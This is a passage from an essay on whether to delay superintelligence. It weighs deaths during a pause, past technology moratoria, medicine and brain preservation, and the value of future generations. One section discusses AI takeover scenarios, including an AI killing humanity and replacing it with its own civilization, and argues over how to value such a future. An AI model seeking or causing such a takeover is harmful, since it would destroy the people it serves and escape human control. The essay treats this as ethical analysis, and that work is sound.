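Even then, the winter might not be permanent. If investment fell by 90% and never recovered, but the price of computation halved every two and a half years, the smaller budget would buy as much computation as the old one after about eight years. If chips improved only half as fast because AI companies were no longer paying for better ones, it would take 17 years. More than a billion people would die in that time at the 2026 rate, so even a temporary winter could be disastrous for people now alive.

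Bostrom offers a better reason for doubting Grace. People might remember superintelligence and still keep putting it off, even if nobody was being irrational. The people in charge might always be relatively young and healthy, so they would have reason to wait, and by the time they were old, others would have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, so the danger is greatest when a single power or an international body controls the timing.

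Past restrictions on technology have ended very differently:

| Restriction | Began | Ended | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | February 1975 | US safety rules in 1976, and approval of human insulin made by bacteria in 1982 |
| US funding for work that could make flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous | October 2014 | December 2017 | Case-by-case review, then another pause in May 2025 |
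| New nuclear plants in California | 1976 | Condition for ending it never met | No new plants approved |
| New nuclear reactors in Sweden | 1980 | 2010 | No new reactor has opened |

The pause on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, fits Grace's prediction. Scientists stopped voluntarily, met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions, and resumed most of the work after seven months. But they had paused only a few kinds of experiment, in a small field with hardly any investors who might have pulled out. A worldwide halt to frontier AI would be far larger and probably longer.

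Nuclear power is better evidence for wolajacy's argument. California stopped approving plants until there was an accepted way to dispose of their spent fuel permanently, and the United States still has no permanent storage site. A pause that lasts until AI is "proven safe" could likewise continue indefinitely. The federal government never banned reactors, but regulators authorized no new construction between 1978 and 2012. Costs had risen, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected, and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 had frightened the public. By the time building resumed, much of the expertise was gone. Two reactors in Georgia opened about seven years late, at more than twice their original budget.

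However, France and later China kept building reactors, while a worldwide ban on AI would allow no such exceptions. Utilities could also burn coal or gas instead, but people who want to stop aging may have no good substitute for superintelligence, which would make them more eager to restart AI development.

An accident can also cause a slump in investment. After 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, investors abandoned the field, and the United States approved no gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. Rushing AI to keep investors interested could therefore lead to an accident that causes the slump wolajacy fears. AI research has recovered from two long slumps, which began in the 1970s and the late 1980s.

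These cases are too few and too different to give a probability, but even a small chance of a permanent halt matters. Suppose that an immediate launch carries a 20% risk, that success gives everyone 1,400 years, and that people would live another 40 years without the technology. A pause with a 5% chance of never ending would have to lower the risk by about four percentage points just to offset that chance.

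### Medicine without superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that delaying superintelligence would lead to more deaths if the technology were safe, but they expect it to kill the people it was supposed to save. They think the sick have alternatives that offer better odds, namely ordinary biomedical research, specialized medical AI and brain preservation, though they give little evidence for this.

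Ordinary research would keep saving lives during a pause. The Global Burden of Disease forecast implies that, without population aging, the death rate would fall by about 1% a year. Over a five-year pause, progress at that pace would prevent about 8 million of the 318 million deaths expected at the 2026 rate. Some newer treatments have much larger effects. In a trial of 157 people with melanoma, adding a personalized vaccine to immunotherapy roughly halved the risk of recurrence or death over about three years. But such treatments target one disease at a time, and the survivors keep aging. Therapies for aging itself could prevent far more deaths if the human trials that are only now starting succeed.

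Narrow AI does a particular task, such as predicting the shape of a protein, but cannot do most human work. Ralston gives AlphaFold and self-driving cars as examples of AI that can save lives without superintelligence. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, so even perfect self-driving cars everywhere would prevent only about 2% of all deaths.

Medical AI could help more people, and some of it already works. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more breast cancers with 44% less work reading scans. Finding a cancer is easier than curing it, though. Because new drugs need years of testing, Bostrom expects even AI just short of superintelligence to lower death rates only slowly. A narrow AI model that designs medicines might also help someone design a pathogen.

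Existing general-purpose models would remain available during a pause, however. Ralston points out that people have only begun to use them, and biologists could keep finding new uses for them throughout a pause. This weakens Barnett's objection that narrow tools achieve too little by themselves. He would have to show how much more progress medicine would make with stronger models than with several more years of using the current ones.

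### Preserving the brain

Brain preservation is meant to protect the structure of a dead person's brain until a later technology can restore the person, so it would not cure anyone during a pause.

In 2018, a method developed by Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy won a prize for preserving a pig's brain so well that the connections between neurons remained visible under an electron microscope. But the method uses a fixative that makes ordinary revival impossible, so someone would have to rebuild or simulate the brain. Other methods avoid fixatives and cool tissue to a glasslike state. In 2023, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported that rat kidneys stored this way for up to 100 days could keep rats alive after transplantation. Tiny worms have kept a learned response to a smell after being cooled and revived. Nobody has revived a mammal from the temperatures used for long-term storage,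 or recovered a memory from a preserved mammalian brain.

Neuroscientists are divided about whether brain preservation could ever work. When Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 of them, the median estimate was about a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain would contain enough information to simulate it.

Hardly anyone has chosen preservation. Since the first case in 1967, organizations have stored several hundred people, and a few thousand more have signed up. Many people die suddenly or far from anyone who could preserve them in time. Dementia destroys the brain structure that the procedure is supposed to protect.

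Yudkowsky and Soares say that preservation offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence. That follows if such an AI would almost certainly kill everyone, but the comparison is closer if the danger is smaller. For example, an 85-year-old might have a 63% chance of living through a five-year pause. Even if the pause removed all the danger, preservation would need a 46% chance of working for waiting to be as good for them as an immediate launch with a 20% risk.

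### Why success would make waiting cheaper

These alternatives don't have to replace superintelligence completely to weaken the case against a pause. If one of them saved a tenth of the people who would otherwise die, a tenth fewer people would die during each year of waiting. Brain preservation would do that if half of dying people chose it and it worked for a fifth of them.

Preventing deaths during a pause can make the best launch date much later. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's simplest timing formula gives a wait of 11 years at the present death rate, 12 years if a tenth of deaths are prevented, and 18 years if half are prevented.

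In Bostrom's example of an aging treatment due within five years, people can reasonably wait longer for superintelligence as soon as they are confident the treatment is coming. A treatment they only hope for has much less effect. Even if people stopped dying altogether, he thinks it could be best to launch superintelligence eventually, provided that life afterward would be much better, people were somewhat impatient for it, and safety kept improving.

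Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI able to offer immortality could almost surely restore a well-preserved brain. Preserving the brains of people who die during a pause could reduce the number of lives lost to the delay, but only if someone eventually builds such an AI or finds another way to revive them.

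## What changes when future generations count

The calculations so far count only people alive now. If people who might live later also count, the deaths during a delay become a tiny part of what is at stake, and safety matters far more than speed. Bostrom argued this in 2003, long before his timing paper, which leaves future generations out.

### Ten trillion lives a second

The argument is that an advanced civilization could use starlight that now falls on empty space to support people, so potential lives are lost for as long as the stars remain unsettled. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many for the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that contains our own, which has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, delaying settlement by a century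 means 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion per second.

His higher estimate counts minds running on computers. Machines powered by a star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. Each star could then power 10²⁵ minds, and one second of delay would mean about 10²⁹ fewer lives.

About two people die every second, so even the lower figure is trillions of times the death toll. These "lost" lives are those of people who never exist, so they are not deaths. But they look like an overwhelming reason to hurry to someone who thinks a good life adds value to the world no matter who lives it or when.

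### From speed to safety

Bostrom then shows that the same reasoning favors caution. Suppose a settled supercluster would flourish for a billion years. A year's delay loses one billionth of that future, and extinction loses all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth 1% of a billion years, or a delay of ten million years. Galaxies last several billion years, so he puts the figure at over ten million years.

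The number of people around each star doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies the loss from delay and the loss from extinction equally. If the future would last T years, a delay of d years breaks even when it lowers existential risk by d/T. For a one-year delay and a billion-year future, that is 0.0000001 percentage points. If only people alive today count, a one-year delay must lower the risk by about 0.78 percentage points to break even, nearly eight million times as much. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their "priority number one, two, three and four".

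The figure of ten million years depends on giving later lives full weight. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a one-year delay reduces the future's value by 1%, however long the future lasts. The reduction in risk needed to justify that delay then rises to about one percentage point. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting, since pain in the year 3000 would hurt as much as pain today. But anyone who accepts the 3% discount rate in Bostrom's 2026 models can't also use the ten-million-year figure.

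### A delay that costs 1% of everyone alive

The argument for caution doesn't require humanity to settle other galaxies. Suppose a delay leads to the deaths of 82 million people, or 1% of those now alive, which would take about 15 months at the 2026 death rate. If an immediate launch killed everyone, 8.2 billion people would die, and any later generations would never be born.

| Who counts | Lives lost if everyone dies | Risk reduction that justifies the delay |
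|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 8.2 billion | 1 point |
| Also one later generation of the same size | 16.4 billion | 0.5 points |
| Also 100 later generations | 828 billion | 0.01 points |
| Also 10,000 later generations | 82 trillion | 0.0001 points |

These generations would be born on Earth with or without the delay, so it would affect them only by making the benefits start later. A hundred generations is only a few thousand years. Someone who finds Bostrom's numbers about stars absurd can still conclude that a small gain in safety is worth the 82 million deaths, provided they count possible people.

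### Counting only the living

On a person-affecting view, future generations don't count. Bostrom's 2003 paper also considers a utilitarian who holds this view. If nobody alive at the time could survive long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then living. That would be terrible, but he puts it on roughly the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would not automatically be the first priority.

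However, he thought it unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance to a breakthrough that saves some people already alive. Those people might then live for billions of subjective years. If additional years and abilities kept improving their lives, even a 1% chance of such a life could outweigh almost everything else. But they would have to be alive when the breakthrough came, so speed would matter to them as well as safety.

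The 2003 paper therefore already contained the result that favors speed. Bostrom reached it again in the 2026 paper by counting only existing people, so the later paper does not retract the earlier one. He had planned to include an analysis from the impersonal view, but left it out because the paper was getting too long, and warned that he might never write it.

One reason to favor the person-affecting view is that a benefit seems to need a recipient. If someone is never born, there is no one to be disappointed. A reader who defended the view on LessWrong added that creating more happy people isn't obviously altruistic while existing people are suffering.

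In a comment on Bostrom's paper, Barnett objected that on the impersonal view, 10²³ possible people will always outweigh eight billion real ones, and called this "a ghastly moral stance". The view does imply that if the future would last a billion years, a century's delay would be worthwhile for a risk reduction of 0.00001 percentage points, although nearly everyone now alive would be dead by then. Defenders can answer that each living person counts as much as anyone else, and that the living are outnumbered.

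Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks the person-affecting view has worse implications. He imagines that everyone becomes infertile but lives happily until death. He is confident that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, yet on a strict person-affecting view the end of humanity would not itself be bad. He also argues that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for a remote chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Someone who holds the view can accept this, but then has to say that it would have been no loss if everyone born since had never existed.

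Another difficulty is that events easily change who is born. As Bostrom notes, any action with large effects on the future will also change which sperm fertilizes which egg. Suppose a reckless policy leaves the world poisoned in 2200. The people living then would not have existed without the policy, so if their lives are still worth living, it has not made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. A supporter of the person-affecting view can avoid it by caring about the welfare of whoever will exist, without caring how many people there are. That would rule out poisoning the world, but it would still give no additional weight to extinction.

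### What the living want

Several readers of Bostrom's 2026 paper objected, like Häggström, that living people care about more than their own lives. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit wrote that ordinary people want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Kulveit also expected people to quote the paper as support for acceleration while ignoring its qualifications.

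Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. He answered the point about children by referring back to his argument that concern for older relatives favors the opposite conclusion. He thought AI could help people understand the world by explaining things better, and noted that most people already find most of their devices mysterious. He said the wish that the world not end belonged in the separate analysis of existential risk that he had set aside.

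A person-affecting view, which counts only existing people, can still count a living woman's wish that humanity continue after her death, because the wish is hers. Bostrom's model omits such wishes because it measures only years and quality of life. A person-affecting view that included them might recommend a much later launch.

How much later depends on how strong the wish is. One reader thought it was weak, citing falling birth rates, rising carbon emissions, and a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked plainly. But more participants did when asked to think about the long-term consequences. Habryka pointed out that governments plan climate policy decades ahead and expect nuclear waste to stay contained for centuries. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens and leave large debts to later ones.

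Habryka had said only that people are far from indifferent to extinction, not that they care about future generations as much as about themselves. Even moderate concern makes a large difference in Bostrom's model. When the reader who had tried giving up 10% of life expectancy for future generations tried giving up half, every wait in Bostrom's basic table became at least 28 years. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a wait of about 38 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 0.35%. People making this sacrifice could still expect 560 more years of life.

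Bostrom treats the person-affecting view as only part of a mixture, and suggests that it might be one voice in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which each moral view has seats according to how plausible it is. Suppose someone gives the impersonal view a 10% chance of being right and expects 100 more generations. If they multiply the value of those generations by 10%, the break-even reduction for the 15-month delay is still only 0.09 points, and future people still dominate the calculation. In a parliament, delegates for the impersonal view would hold a tenth of the seats and might win only a modest concession, such as a somewhat longer wait. The two methods can therefore give very different answers even when people agree on how plausible each view is.

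### If AI systems took our place

Barnett also challenges the impersonal case for delay on its own terms. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no intelligent life to settle the stars, but an AI that did so would presumably survive, build its own civilization and perhaps spread through space. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but AI systems might still live the 10²³ later lives. In his view, someone who considers those lives worthless because they are not human is no longer reasoning as an impartial utilitarian.

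If the replacement were as good as what it replaced, the astronomical numbers would cancel out. Only the danger to living people and the medicine that might save them would still count, and the result would again be the 0.78 points.

Let q be the value of the future that AI successors would create, as a share of the value of a future in which humans stay in control. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point then preserves 1% × (1 − q) of the value of the human-controlled future. If q is 0.9 and the future lasts a billion years, this is worth a delay of a million years. Barnett therefore has to show that a future run by AI successors would be about as good as one under human control, or better, and not only that AI systems could have valuable lives.

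Some people doubt this because AI systems might not be conscious, in which case the galaxy could be full of activity that nobody experiences. Barnett thinks this objection wrongly treats biology as special. Bostrom's higher 2003 estimate also counted minds on computers. But a 10% chance that the successors would have no experiences lowers the expected value of their future by a tenth, unless that future would be better than ours in some other way.

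Barnett's broader defense is that nobody knows which future would be better. If the chances of a better and a worse one balanced exactly, q would be 1 on average. The best reply is that the chances don't seem to balance. An AI that had killed eight billion people to get what it wanted would have given some evidence that it cared little about others. It might create hardly any minds, or minds that suffer. Humans who stayed in control could still create AI systems with good lives, and could hand over power later if that seemed wise, but they couldn't reverse a takeover. Human cruelty to animals is a reason to doubt that people would choose well. Even so, the reply gives a reason for delay that doesn't depend on favoring humans merely for being human.

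A takeover followed by a bleak future also fits the definition of existential catastrophe that Bostrom used in 2003. Under that definition, an existential catastrophe either wipes out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limits its potential. Such a takeover would do the second.

### Can anyone predict the far future?

Barnett also argues that the distant effects of slowing AI are too uncertain to justify large, definite harms now. He notes that experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over the next 20 or 30 years, and that hardly anyone would support a devastating war because of a calculated benefit over the next billion years. He thinks AI policy should meet the same standard, and that supporters of delay must show that delaying would permanently improve the future, since it might only postpone a world run by AI.

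Extinction is an exception to the usual uncertainty, because its effects don't fade. Charlie Guthmann, replying to Barnett, imagined someone five million years ago trying to predict what the arrival of humans would mean for chimpanzees. That person could not have foreseen the details, but might have foreseen that there would be fewer chimpanzees. Similarly, if humans die out this century, there will be none in a million years. It is harder to say whether that is a loss. Guthmann pointed out that aliens might settle the space humans would have used, and that people disagree about whether the future would contain more good than bad.

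The demand for a permanent effect is reasonable, but a delay can meet it if researchers use the time to fix a flaw that would have killed everyone. That benefit lasts as long as humanity does. Launching the same system a year later without having learned anything has no such benefit. Barnett expects little from a halt, because aircraft, elevators and anesthesia became safer mainly through widespread use. A commenter called titotal replied that people adapt more easily when a technology spreads gradually, which is a reason not to speed it up. Aircraft also became safer because people could investigate crashes, and nobody could investigate a launch that killed everyone.

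Uncertainty alone does little to weaken Bostrom's result. If preventing extinction had only a one-in-a-million chance of leading to his billion-year future, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would still be worth ten years of delay. Barnett can reasonably refuse to base policy on tiny chances of enormous benefits. But that objection is weaker against the case with 100 later generations, which requires only that humanity would otherwise survive for a few thousand years.

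### Other dangers during a delay

Protecting future generations also means considering what else could destroy them during a delay, as Binder's model does. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike or nuclear war, builds up for as long as humanity is exposed to it, while a step risk comes all at once, as when someone launches the first superintelligence. Delay can reduce the step risk, but it lengthens exposure to state risks, most of which a well-behaved superintelligence could have removed.

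McAleese guesses that launching superintelligence in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk of existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that risk by about one percentage point. He would therefore delay if a year of waiting adds less than one point of other existential risk, and hurry if it adds more. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 points a year.

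Human-made dangers are much larger. Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* for everything except AI total roughly 9% over a century, mostly from engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies. That is about 0.09 percentage points a year, still far below McAleese's one point. Together, these figures imply waiting nearly 50 years, until superintelligence is almost safe. At the 2026 rate, 3.2 billion people would die in that time.

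Both inputs are guesses, and McAleese's could easily be too optimistic. If safety research removed only 0.05 percentage points of risk a year and AI risk were low, delay would increase the total danger. The rule also has to allow for the chance that the launch would have destroyed what other dangers threaten, as with deaths during a delay. If the risk at launch were 50%, other dangers would have to reach two points a year, instead of one, before hurrying made sense.

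The order in which technologies arrive also matters. Synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology could bring step risks of their own, and delaying superintelligence might leave humanity to face them without its help, as Yudkowsky feared in the late 1990s. McAleese suggests differential technological development, or speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Slowing superintelligence but not dangerous biology could make the order worse.

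If humanity needs superintelligence to reach other stars, a pause that never ended could itself be an existential catastrophe. On the impersonal view, then, a pause that is certain to end after several decades is far better than one that is meant to be short but might become permanent.

Disasters that fall short of extinction matter more on the person-affecting view. Bostrom gives the examples of a big nuclear war and a bad engineered pandemic, from which humanity might eventually recover. Suppose a war that kills half the world has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, and superintelligence would prevent it. The risk of war would raise the yearly chance of death for people now alive from 0.78% to about 1.03%, so a year's delay would have to add roughly a third more safety to be justified. For someone concerned only with humanity's distant future, the same war would hardly change the calculation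 if the survivors could rebuild.
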